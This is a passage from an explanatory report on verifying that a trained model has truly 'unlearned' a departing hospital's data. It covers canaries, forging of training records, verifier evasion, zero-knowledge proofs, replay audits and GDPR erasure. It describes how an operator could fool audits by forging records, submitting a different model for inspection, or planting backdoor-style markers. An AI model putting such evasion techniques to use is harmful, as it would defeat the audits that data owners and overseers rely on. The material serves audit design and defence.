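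The tiny probabilities may be inaccurate because they assume that each query succeeds or fails independently and that the user knows p and q exactly. They also use average rates, which can mislead in individual cases. When many users take part, two may choose similar patterns, and a user whose data has been removed could then see a high rate because of the other user's marker. The service must also be unable to tell who is asking, or it could give that user answers from a special model.

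A hospital would have to change Athena's design, which deliberately mislabels data, because E shouldn't teach a diagnostic model that patients with a certain combination of test results have a disease they don't have. E could instead use invented records with an impossible combination of codes and a harmless administrative label as the target. Because hospitals A to D rely on the same model, E should also tell them in advance that it will plant markers, without saying which records contain them.

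### When the markers disappear

Athena's experiments compared models trained with a user's data to models trained without it. Each model was trained on both the markers and the genuine records or on neither, so the markers are a good guide to whether the records were used. Sharding and full retraining also remove both, provided the operator excludes everything E contributed.

Approximate unlearning can disable a planted backdoor completely while the model still retains the user's real data. In *SMS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that during approximate unlearning a model's accuracy falls much faster on backdoored samples than on genuine ones. This is plausible because nothing in the retain set supports the backdoor's odd association, so a small change to the weights may be enough to break it. An operator who discovers the markers could also remove them and leave the genuine records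 in place.

Their alternative adds a secret pattern to the user's genuine records without changing the labels. The operator trains the model on its main task and on an additional task that makes it learn the whole record, including the pattern. After unlearning, the user checks whether the model's outputs still show signs of the pattern. Wang and colleagues report that this works with exact and approximate unlearning methods on three datasets. The approach ties the marker more closely to the data, but the operator has to agree to a different training procedure from the start. The check also still detects the pattern rather than the record's medical content.

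A surviving canary is therefore much more informative than a missing one. If 12 of E's 20 canaries still rank first, removal has failed, unless copies reached the model some other way. If none do, E knows only that the canaries are gone. E learns more if it also compares the genuine letters it contributed with genuine letters it held back at random, since an operator can't pass that test just by finding and deleting the invented patients. Both checks depend on random choices that E has to make before it contributes its data.

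## Why a model's weights alone cannot prove removal

Membership inference and canaries test a model through its outputs. The operator could also give hospital E the new weights and a record of every step that produced them. This seems like stronger evidence, because E's experts could repeat the steps and confirm that none used E's data. Thudi and colleagues argue that even this would not prove removal, because an operator could write an equally plausible record for a model that did learn from E's data.

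### One model with two possible histories

The record follows a method called proof of learning, which Jia and others designed so that a company could show it had done the work of training a model. It lists the checkpoints, the minibatch that led from each checkpoint to the next, and settings such as the step size. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the step and checks that the distance between the result and the next recorded checkpoint is below a tolerance. The tolerance usually has to be above zero because repeating a training step rarely produces exactly the same numbers.

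The argument then goes like this:

1. A training step uses the records in a minibatch only through their average gradient.
2. Different minibatches can have nearly the same average gradient.
3. For a step that used E's records, there may therefore be a minibatch without them that leads to nearly the same next checkpoint.
4. If this is true of every such step, the operator can list the other minibatches in the record and leave all the checkpoints as they are. Each step still passes, and no weight has changed.
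5. The same weights and checkpoints then fit two histories, one with E's data and one without, and a verifier can't tell from them which is true.

Rewriting a record in this way is called forging. The potassium model from the first section shows why the second premise is plausible. Suppose its one weight, w, is trained with a squared loss on two patients at a time. A patient from E with a reading of 4.6 and one from A with 3.8 give an average gradient of 2 × (w − 4.2). Patients from B and C with readings of 4.1 and 4.3 give exactly the same average gradient, so either pair moves the weight by the same amount.

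Thudi and colleagues extend their analogy of the borrowed Lego blocks by supposing that the builder can paint one friend's block to look like another's. When a friend asks for a block back, the builder paints it and claims never to have used it. The training record is like a photo album of the castle being built. A thief who stole only the finished castle would struggle to produce a convincing album, which is why proof of learning seemed suitable for ownership disputes. But the builder already has the album and needs to repaint only a few blocks in some of the pictures.

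"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" (Thudi et al., 2022) concludes that an operator can't prove unlearning by presenting a model's weights or a plausible training record. The operator can only show that it ran a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can audit that procedure.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise simply describes minibatch training. The second is an empirical matter for any given model, although Thudi and colleagues also support it with a theorem. They start from the fact that averages over many records vary less than single records do. Let b be the number of records in a minibatch, and let σ measure how much the updates from single records vary. The chance that a minibatch's update differs from the overall average update by ε or more is at most

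σ² ÷ (b × ε²).

As the minibatch size b grows, all minibatches give almost the same update, so one can replace another. This leads to a proof that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that can be forged using a completely different dataset.

The larger dataset may have to be very large. If σ is 0.01 and ε is 0.000001, the limit is uninformative unless a minibatch has more than 100 million records, and the five hospitals have 100,000 in total. Forging may well be possible with far fewer, because the operator needs to find only one good match, even if a typical minibatch matches poorly. But the theorem doesn't prove that anyone could forge the hospitals' own record. It also assumes that both datasets come from the same population, which would be untrue if E treats unusual patients.

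*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from the theorem. It treats forging as "a fundamental limitation of the notion itself", where the notion is unlearning defined by which data a model used, and proposes judging the deployed model's outputs instead. That would suit a patient who fears exposure, but not a hospital that objects to the continued use of its data.

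Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a network with about 62,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. They tried to replace a single record in the training steps that had used it. With minibatches of 1,000, the forged step missed the recorded checkpoint by about 10^−6. When they could draw on only a sixtieth of the data, the distance was still below 10^−4. They call these initial results and accept that some verification schemes might catch the forgery. Whether 10^−6 is small depends on the distance an honest operator's record would show.

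### What an honest replay looks like

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. Honest replays differ slightly because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips often select the fastest method for a calculation when they run it, and different methods add numbers in different orders.

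For the digit-recognition network, with minibatches of 100, the largest distances in honest replays were roughly these:

| Settings | Same type of chip | Different type of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10^−8 | 10^−7 |
| Fixed order of calculation | 0 | 10^−6 |

They also tested small networks for census data, photographs and film reviews. At ordinary precision on the same type of chip, no honest replay was off by more than about 10^−6. Forgeries that replaced a whole minibatch were off by at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. With the coarsest number format, which makes honest replays less exact, they were still off by about 100 times the largest honest error.

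Forging one record in a minibatch gave less consistent results. The distance was sometimes close to the honest range and sometimes nearly 100,000 times too large, depending on how well the model already predicted the record. A well-predicted record has a small gradient and hardly affects the average. Early in training, or with a difficult record, the gradient is large, and the researchers found no good substitute. A record normally appears once in every pass through the data, so a forger must replace it each time, and a single bad match can expose the forgery. Suliman and colleagues conclude that a verifier who has first measured the honest error can detect the existing attacks.

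This is reassuring for E, because a whole hospital's data is harder to hide than one patient's. About a fifth of each minibatch came from E, and the forgeries got worse quickly as the replaced share grew. E's records were also used in practically every step, so a verifier who replays a few steps at random will almost certainly test some that the operator had to forge. One patient's record appears in only one of the 1,000 steps in a pass, so a verifier who replays 50 of them has a 5 per cent chance of checking that step.

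### Choosing the tolerance

The verifier still has to choose a tolerance, and Suliman and colleagues show how this can go wrong. If the verifier measures an honest error of 10^−8 on its own chip and uses that as the limit, an honest operator who trained on another type of chip might be off by 10^−6 and fail. If the verifier relaxes the limit to avoid such mistakes, more forgeries will pass. The survey by Xue and colleagues reports forged records passing at a tolerance of 10^−3, but that is about a thousand times the largest honest error in the ordinary-precision tests, so it is weak evidence that forgeries would pass a stricter check.

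Another answer is to allow no error. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of samples could have produced the same training step. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments. In a talk on the work, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to resolve disputes over training data. The argument is that a replay with the original random seeds, software and hardware should match exactly, so any difference is evidence of foul play.

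Suliman and colleagues consider this too strict as a general rule because the original hardware is often unavailable, but they accept that it may be necessary for high-stakes uses such as medical models. Five hospitals could plan for it with a contract that requires the operator to fix the order of calculation during training and to keep a machine of the same type for later checks. Training might be slower because the chips would not always use the fastest method.

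### Whether perfect forgeries exist

A strict tolerance would not help against a forgery with no error. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic framework intended to resist forging, calls this kind of forgery "exact". Suliman and colleagues analyzed it mathematically for simple networks and found that if each step uses only one record, no two different records with ordinary labels can produce the same gradient. With larger minibatches, infinitely many others can produce the same gradient, provided that the values in a record can be any numbers.

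The invented images that matched a real minibatch weren't guaranteed to have valid pixel values, which in an ordinary image are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find matching images with valid values, and they conjecture that doing so may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. An invented hospital stay would similarly need valid codes, and hospitals A to D could check whether the patient existed.

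Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask instead how much of the space of possible records could stand in for a given one. Let d be the number of values in a record, and r roughly the number of directions in which a record can change with little effect on its gradient. Under certain conditions, the share of possible stand-ins shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2).

If d is 10 and r is 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this limit by a factor of 10,000. They infer that a forger would need highly unusual data, which statistical checks on the listed minibatches could reveal.

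Their result makes chance matches unlikely, but a forger searches deliberately and may still find a match even if very few exist. Duplicates are another exception. If A imported a patient's record from E, A's copy has exactly the same gradient as E's, so a verifier would see a perfect match and nothing odd about the data.

### What remains of the argument

These findings do not change the point about definitions. Different data can lead to the same weights, so a model's closeness to a retrained one does not show E how the operator obtained its weights. Certified unlearning has the same limitation. Thudi and colleagues note that its guarantees still require someone to verify that the operator ran the certified algorithm.

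They go too far, however, when they suggest that forging also undermines exact unlearning as a definition. In their framework, a training record is valid whatever order the minibatches come in, and they leave restrictions on the order to future work. The definition used earlier compares the operator's result with Train(R), and Train normally chooses minibatches at random. An operator who picks minibatches to imitate the old ones isn't running Train, even if every listed record belongs to A to D. The definition therefore still holds, but E must also verify that the minibatches were chosen at random. A replay checks only the arithmetic of each step, so the hospitals should have the order fixed in advance by a random number that the operator can't choose.

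### Denying a membership finding

The same technique could help an operator dispute a test result. Suppose E uses membership inference and reports that the model trained on a certain patient's record. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) propose that the operator could reply with a "proof of repudiation", a training record that omits the patient but produces almost the same model. They argue this would raise reasonable doubt in court, however accurate the membership test was.

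They judged a reply successful if membership tests gave the same results on the original model and on the one rebuilt from the rewritten record. Replies succeeded for at least 98.8 per cent of the training images of handwritten digits and 87.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs. But this standard is easier to meet than a replay within the honest error. Suliman and colleagues criticise this and the other forging studies for not comparing the two.

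Kong and colleagues also found cases where an operator can't deny having used a patient's data. The clearest is a linear model with a weight for each diagnosis code. If one of E's patients is the only patient with a certain code, no other patient's gradient can change that code's weight, so a training record that omits the patient can't account for the change. Rewriting the training record generally fails for outliers, so E's case is strongest for its most unusual patients. It also fails if the accuser knows how many patients' data the model trained on, because the rewritten record draws on a smaller set. The members of a five-hospital consortium would probably know that number.

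Even a flawless repudiation shows only that the model could have arisen without the record, not that it probably did. If 12 of E's 20 canaries rank first, the operator's alternative training history would not explain such an extraordinary coincidence. E also usually disputes whether its data still influences the model, not whether the data was used in training.

The operator also couldn't simply give hospital E the rewritten record, because it lists the other hospitals' patients and sharing it would violate their privacy. Kong and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could check the record, or that the operator could use cryptography to prove it valid without revealing the data.

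### Looking inside both models

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) found that operators could pass common tests without removing the data. Many of those tests rely on the model's answers, which reach E through a service the operator controls. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose examining the model's internal representations, or hidden states.

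Their verifier needs the models from before and after removal, the forget set, an equal number of retained records for comparison, and some further reference records. It doesn't need the weights, the gradients or a training record. For each record, it measures four changes between the two models:

- which units respond most strongly
- the direction of the representation as a whole
- which reference records are its nearest neighbours
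- how closely it fits with reference records that have the same label

Suppose that, after removal, an average record from E keeps only 4 of its 10 nearest neighbours, while a similar record from A keeps 8. Ordinary retraining might change every record's neighbours a little, but the extra change is specific to E. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the verifier repeatedly shuffles the "removed" and "retained" labels among the records. It accepts the removal if at least two of the four measures differ clearly from the shuffled results.

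Zhou and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet34 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet50 on FaceScrub, a collection of faces. The verifier correctly accepted 98.9 per cent of removals when the request covered a whole category or person, and 94.9 per cent when it covered a sample of a tenth of the records. It also rejected nearly all the deceptive submissions. Without the retained records, the verifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 84.2 and 77.4 per cent.

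The verifier could distinguish removal from at least some other changes to the model. In one control, the researchers trained the model further on the records it was supposed to forget, which changed the records' representations but strengthened what it had learned about them. The verifier rejected 96.8 per cent of these models for category requests and 92.9 per cent for sample requests.

A pass is still weaker evidence than the headline figures suggest. Four of the six removal methods were approximate, and the study counted it as correct to accept them. The verifier therefore detects that a removal method ran, which doesn't show that no influence remains. It also often missed incomplete removal:

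| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, category request | Accepted, sample request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| All | 99.6% | 96.1% |

Suppose E thinks the operator is equally likely to have removed all 20,000 records or only 15,000. With the rates for sample requests, a pass would raise E's probability of full removal only from 50 to about 60 per cent. The test is much better at detecting an operator who removed nothing.

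E's departure also differs from both kinds of request in the study. If most of E's patients resemble those of A to D, honest retraining may leave the model's representations of E's patients almost unchanged, and the verifier might wrongly reject it. The method worked on other image networks, including a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to future work and did not test diagnostic records. The deceptive submissions in their main tests changed only the model's answers. They argue that changing the internal representations convincingly would be much harder, but a test against an operator who knew the method would be more demanding.

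The largest gap, which lies outside the method itself, is that the inspected model may not be the one in use. Zhou and colleagues assume that the representations come from the submitted model, and they leave open whether that model is the one in service. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone can match the model in use to the one in the training record, since replaying the record would otherwise be pointless. An operator could submit an honestly retrained model for inspection while doctors at A to D kept using the old one. An inspector could send the same new cases to both models and compare the answers, but reliably linking the inspected model to the deployed one requires cryptographic or hardware evidence.

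## Proving how a model was trained

Because different data can produce the same weights, hospital E needs evidence about the training process. Suppose the operator says it retrained the diagnostic model on the records of hospitals A to D. Those hospitals can't let E read their patients' records, and the operator may not want to hand over the weights. A cryptographic proof can show E that the retraining happened while keeping both the records and the weights secret. Other methods take less computation, such as having an auditor repeat part of the training or using a chip that signs a record of the software it ran, but E has to trust the auditor or the chip's manufacturer.

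### What the evidence has to tie together

Proving that every training step was correct is not enough. The operator could start from the old shared model, train it for one more pass on the records of A to D, and prove each step of that pass. None of those steps uses E's records, but the starting weights already contain E's influence. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, therefore require a public starting model, as well as a fixed list of data, a fixed way of choosing minibatches and a fixed update rule. E needs a few more things:

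| What the evidence must fix | What the operator could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| Training data | Use records that nobody listed, including E's |
| Starting weights | Start from a model that E's data had shaped |
| Algorithm and settings | Skip steps or use a different update rule |
| Randomness | Choose minibatches that imitate E's |
| Resulting weights | Prove the training of one model and deliver another |
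| Model in service | Retrain honestly but let doctors keep using the old model |

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found some of these loopholes by removing safeguards from their own auditing system. Without a fingerprint of the agreed settings, a provider could swap the base model undetected. Without fingerprints of the minibatches, it could train on data outside the agreed dataset.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

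A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing one digit in a patient's record gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody can find two records that give the same string. The operator commits to a record by publishing its hash, because an altered record would no longer match the published hash. Someone who suspects that a patient has a particular diagnosis could hash a record containing that guess and look for a match, so the operator should add a secret random number to each medical record before hashing it.

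With a Merkle tree, an operator can commit to a whole dataset using one hash. For four records, the operator hashes each record, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. Hashing those two results gives a single hash, the root. To show that the third record is in the dataset, the operator reveals only the hash of the fourth record and the combined hash of the first two. Anyone who has the third record can then recalculate the root. For 100,000 records, the operator needs to reveal only 17 hashes.

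### A protocol for proving removal

A path to the root shows that a record is in the dataset, but E needs to know that its records are not. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, solve this by keeping one list of records in use and another of removed records. They commit to each list with a hash chain instead of a Merkle tree. Each hash in the chain covers one record and the previous hash, so the last one depends on the whole list. For the hospitals, the protocol would work like this:

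1. Everyone agrees on the starting weights, the training algorithm and the removal algorithm. Both lists start empty.
2. When the hospitals add records, the operator trains the model and publishes commitments to the weights and both lists. It also proves that the agreed algorithm produced those weights from the listed records, and that no record is on both lists.
3. When E leaves, the operator moves the hashes of E's records to the removed list, runs the removal algorithm, and publishes new commitments and a new proof.
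4. The operator shows E that each of its records is on the removed list. Since the lists don't overlap, none of those records can still be in use.
5. Every later proof must show that the removed list has kept all its old entries, so the operator can't add E's records back the following month.

Someone has to keep checking those later proofs. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that E can stop checking once it has left, if a majority of the users are honest and keep checking. This is a weak safeguard for a five-hospital consortium, because hospitals A to D benefit if E's data stays in the model. It would be safer to have an outside auditor check the proofs.

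The proofs in steps 2 and 3 can be zero-knowledge proofs. To produce one, the operator rewrites the training as a long list of additions and multiplications. Take the model whose only weight is the average potassium level, and suppose the weight is 4.1, the next patient's reading is 3.9 and the step size is 0.1. With a squared loss, the update is

new weight = 4.1 − 0.1 × 2 × (4.1 − 3.9) = 4.06.

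The operator proves that the committed numbers satisfy this equation, and the corresponding equation for every other update, without revealing the patient's reading. The proof combines the equations using random numbers that the operator can't predict when it makes its commitments, so a false equation would almost certainly make the check fail. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one common technique, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of checking. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

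Checking can be quick, but producing the proof is slow. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a linear model for three passes on 100 records with ten values each, then removed ten of the records:

| Removal method | Time to prove removal | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting the removed records' stored updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Raising the loss on the removed records | 53 s | 20 s |

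Proving the initial training took nearly 10 minutes for a neural network with two hidden neurons and 24 minutes for one with four. For linear models, the proving time grew in proportion to the amount of data. At the rate measured on the largest benchmark dataset tested, proving the training of a linear model on 80,000 records with ten values each would take more than two days.

The two faster methods are also less reliable. Subtracting stored updates gave the wrong weight in the two-hospital example, but the operator could still produce a valid proof that it had done the subtraction. E therefore has to decide whether the removal algorithm is good enough before agreeing to it.

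### Random minibatches and similar records

*zkUnlearner* adds protection against forging by selecting minibatches with a verifiable random function. The operator applies a secret key to an agreed input, which gives a random-looking number and a proof that the operator calculated it correctly. That number determines which records the model trains on next.

With 80,000 retained records and minibatches of 100, an operator that can choose its own minibatches could search about 10^332 of them for a good imitation. With verifiable sampling, it gets only 800 minibatches per pass and can't choose their contents. The operator must register its key before anyone knows the input. Otherwise, it could try many keys and keep the one that gave the most useful order.

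Random sampling doesn't help if a retained record has almost the same gradient as a removed one. Before each update, the operator therefore also proves whether any record in the minibatch has a gradient within a set distance of the removed record's gradient. *zkUnlearner* leaves open what to do with matching records. Deleting them could remove hospital A's legitimate data, and a malicious participant could exploit a deletion rule to force other people's data out of the model.

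This check would be difficult to use when a whole hospital leaves. Comparing 80,000 retained records with 20,000 removed ones takes 1.6 billion comparisons per pass. Retained and removed records of routine pneumonia would probably match very often, even if the operator was honest.

*zkUnlearner* also hides which records have left, and how many. The dataset stays fixed, and each record has a secret bit, 1 if it is in use and 0 if it has been removed. The operator multiplies each record's contribution by its bit, so removed records contribute nothing. The operator must also combine each new set of bits with the old one, so that a 0 can never become a 1 again.

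The paper goes too far in criticising Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol for working only when every update uses the full dataset. They trained on one record at a time and allowed the public settings to include a random seed. A seed could provide similar protection if it came from an independent source after the hospitals had fixed the dataset.

For a minibatch of 50 records, *zkUnlearner* took 0.37 seconds to prove one step of a linear model and 0.94 seconds for a network with four hidden neurons. The similarity check took 0.62 seconds. These times are encouraging, but the models are tiny.

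### How far the proofs scale

Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and others, 2024) can prove the training of much larger networks. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen takes 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, to prove each training step on VGG-11, an image model with 10.1 million weights. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 102 days. At the same rate, proving one pass over the hospitals' retain set would take about eight days, but a diagnostic model with 76.9 million weights is more than seven times the size of VGG-11.

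Proving fine-tuning looks more practical. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains only small added components. Xia and colleagues report that each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step for their own system, but don't give the model's size.

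Suppose the hospitals had fine-tuned a public language model on their discharge letters in this way. When E left, the operator could repeat the fine-tuning without E's letters. Proving 1,000 steps would take about 34 to 69 hours, which seems acceptable for something that happens once. The operator would also need to prove that every minibatch came from the committed letters of A to D.

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (*ZK-APEX*, 2025) consider proofs of full retraining impractical and prove an approximate removal instead. They designed the method for phones and other devices that adapt a shared model to their owners' data, but it could also apply to the copies at hospitals A to D. The operator would tell each hospital which weights matter most for the removed data. The hospital would set those weights to zero, adjust the others to recover accuracy on its own patients, and prove, without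 revealing its model, that it had followed the procedure. The proof took about two hours for an image model. It does not show that the data's influence is gone, and a hospital could run the procedure on one copy while keeping another.

### Proving a test result instead

*zkLLMPoT* avoids the computation needed to prove training by proving only how the finished model behaves. After the operator commits to the model's weights, the auditor chooses some text. The operator then calculates the model's loss on that text and proves that the result is correct. For 512 tokens, the estimated proof time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations, not measurements of a complete proof. The proof does not show which data trained the model.

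It could still make membership inference more trustworthy. Suppose E uses coin flips to choose 100 letters to contribute and 100 similar ones to hold back. Without a proof, the operator could later report false losses or calculate them with a different model. Proving the losses for all 200 letters would take about two to three hours for a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, if each letter fits within 512 tokens. E would not need to see the weights.

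The test would have the same statistical limits as before. E would also have to show the operator the letters it had held back, so it couldn't safely use them to test a later model, because the operator might have trained on them by then.

E also needs to know that doctors are using the committed model. A proof for an individual prediction can show this. In Xia and colleagues' overview, one system takes 21.8 seconds to prove a prediction by GPT-2, a small language model, while another takes nearly 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens. Because proofs can take this long, Hospital A could request them for a few randomly chosen cases. It should ask only after receiving the model's answers. Otherwise, the operator could use the retrained model just for the cases it knew A would check.

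### Replaying part of the training

If an auditor is allowed to see the data and weights, the operator doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. The auditor can repeat some of the training steps and compare the results. In the design that Xia and colleagues propose in *ReplayAudit*, this works as follows:

1. Before training, the parties commit to the dataset, the base model and the settings.
2. The operator commits to a record of every step. At regular intervals, it also saves everything needed to resume training from that point.
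3. When training ends, the operator seals the records so that it can't change them unnoticed.
4. A public source of random numbers then determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it and repeats the training from there.

Xia and colleagues built a simplified version and tested it on 100 steps of fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model, in which they had planted three violations. The auditor chose ten steps at random and rejected the run after finding a false report about one of the updates. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training.

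Random checks would catch an operator who kept using all of E's data, but they can easily miss a few bad steps. If 10 out of 200 steps break the rules, checking ten at random finds at least one violation 41 per cent of the time. The records of 200 patients with a rare disorder would fit into two minibatches. If training took 800 steps, with one minibatch per step, ten random checks would find at least one of those two only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

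The tested version also doesn't check that the records in a minibatch belong to the committed dataset, though it does confirm that the minibatch matches its recorded hash. The full design includes the missing check, which is the one that matters most to E.

### Replaying on different hardware

Rounding differences can make an honest replay fail on a different type of chip. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give this example:

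(65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) − (65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001)

The correct answer is 0.002. One NVIDIA chip, the A100, gives 0.0020, while another, the L40S, gives 0.

The simplest solution is to use the same type of chip and the same software for both training and auditing. Xia and colleagues did this with models of 7 to 14 billion weights and exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested. The necessary settings and record-keeping together slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50 per cent.

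In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the need for matching chips by training a language model with 1.6 billion weights using calculations that give exactly the same result on different types of hardware. For example, every machine adds numbers in the same order and treats extremely small numbers as zero. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer, but training cost about five times as much as usual. For a small diagnostic model, this method might be cheaper than keeping an old machine available for years. The hospitals would still need a trusted auditor, because they can't publish their records as *OPEN-1B* published its training data.

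*Hawkeye* lets the operator train at full speed. It reproduces the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA chips exactly on an ordinary processor, as long as the auditor knows which chip the operator used. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a training step, but the auditor also has to reproduce the other calculations. Ordinary processors are much slower than these chips, so *Hawkeye* is better for checking selected steps than for repeating a whole run.

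### Attested hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware signs a measurement of the software. This process, called attestation, lets someone elsewhere confirm which program is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how recent NVIDIA chips extend this protection to graphics processors and the connections between them.

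E could use attestation to confirm that the operator ran an approved training program. Attestation covers the software but not the data it later reads, so the program should also hash the training records and final weights and include both hashes in a signed report. Once the model is in service, attestation could also confirm that an approved program checks the hash of the weights before answering doctors' questions, which would avoid a separate proof for every prediction.

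Xia and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that protected hardware is fast. It avoids the need for a zero-knowledge proof, which is slow to produce. Training across several chips may still take longer than usual because the hardware has to encrypt the large amounts of data that the chips exchange.

Older graphics processors don't have this protection, and training a large model entirely in the protected area of an ordinary processor is often impractical. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead keeps the model and the random numbers in the protected area and uses an unprotected graphics processor to calculate the gradients. The protected program then checks a random sample of the results by recalculating them. If the hospitals used this design, the protected program could also choose the minibatches, so the operator couldn't select them to imitate E's data.

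E would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which probably has less reason than the operator to keep E's data in the model. Eisenhofer and colleagues warn that such chips have limited memory, depend on the manufacturer to sign results, and can leak secrets through side channels, such as how long a computation takes. A serious flaw in the chip could undermine the evidence even if the manufacturer and the operator were both honest.

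### What these methods leave open

All these methods depend on an honest list of training data. The operator could use the old shared model to write 5,000 artificial discharge letters and add them to the retain set. None of the new letters would have the same hash as one of E's, so the operator could prove that it had excluded every record on the removed list. But the retrained model could still learn some of what the old model had learned from E. To prevent this, each remaining hospital could sign a commitment to its own records, and the training program could reject anything without a signature.

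Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, because changing one digit gives a record a new hash. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, the hash also covers the owner's identity, so even an exact copy at hospital A counts as a separate record. This makes sense if A is entitled to keep its copy, but an operator could abuse the rule by relabelling E's records as A's. ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lets auditors ask questions about committed data and models without seeing them. The hospitals might use a similar system to count close matches to E's records, though they would still have to decide which ones to remove.

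A proof about the new model also doesn't show what happened to the old one. The operator could retrain honestly and still keep the old weights on another server, and a software firm could continue to use a model it had distilled from them.

If the hospitals made no commitments when they began, the operator may be unable to prove how it trained the old model or that a saved checkpoint dates from before E joined. It can still prove a full retraining, because Hospitals A to D can commit to their records now and the operator can start from new random weights rather than from the old model. The missing commitments mainly affect removal methods that need less computation, because those start from old weights or stored updates whose history E can't check.

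## What the law lets a leaving party demand

If Hospital E and one of its patients both ask the operator to remove the same record, the law gives them different claims. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, even if no contract mentions it. Organisations have no such right, so E must rely mostly on its contract, copyright or trade secret law.

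The end of E's contract does not count as an erasure request from its 20,000 patients. The operator has to deal with a single patient's erasure request even if E stays.

The GDPR does help E indirectly if the operator is only E's processor, meaning that it handles personal data on E's behalf. E is then the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. Article 28 requires their contract to provide that the operator will delete or return the data when the service ends, whichever E chooses. But an operator that trains a model for five hospitals, or for its own product, may well be more than a processor. If it and the hospitals decide together what the model is for, they are joint controllers. Article 28 then doesn't govern their relationship, though a patient can take an erasure request to any of them.

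### The patient's right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives several grounds for erasure. The most relevant for E's patient apply when the patient has withdrawn consent and the operator has no other legal basis, when the patient has objected and the operator has no overriding reason to continue, or when the operator used the data unlawfully. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful, but an operator that still holds the patient's data needs a legal basis for keeping it.

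An exception for scientific research lets a controller refuse erasure if it would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. This test is hard to meet for one routine record out of 100,000. It might be easier to meet if the study is about a rare disorder and the patient is one of the very few who have it. The exception covers only the research itself, so the operator would struggle to rely on it once doctors were using the model for ordinary care.

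A patient's record can be hard to find. According to *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), a controller that no longer needs to identify people doesn't have to keep their identities just to answer requests to exercise their data rights. The person can supply further information to help. If the operator holds records under code numbers and only E can link the codes to names, a patient may need E's help to find the right record, so E should not destroy that link on the day it leaves.

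### Whether weights contain personal data

Erasing the patient's record from the training files is the easy part. The right reaches the model only if the weights themselves contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about that. In July 2024, the Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the city's data protection authority, argued that language models store none:

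1. A language model handles the name "Mia Müller" only as tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
2. The weights record how tokens relate to one another across all the training text. That "ller" often follows "Mü" is a fact about language, not about Mia Müller.
3. The EU's Court of Justice has treated codes such as vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. Tokens and the relationships between them do not.
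4. Researchers have extracted training data from some models, but EU law counts only lawful means of identification that don't take disproportionate effort. These attacks need expertise and access to the training data, and may be illegal in Germany.

Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that people can exercise their GDPR rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. It added that a company may use a model even if another company broke the law in training it.

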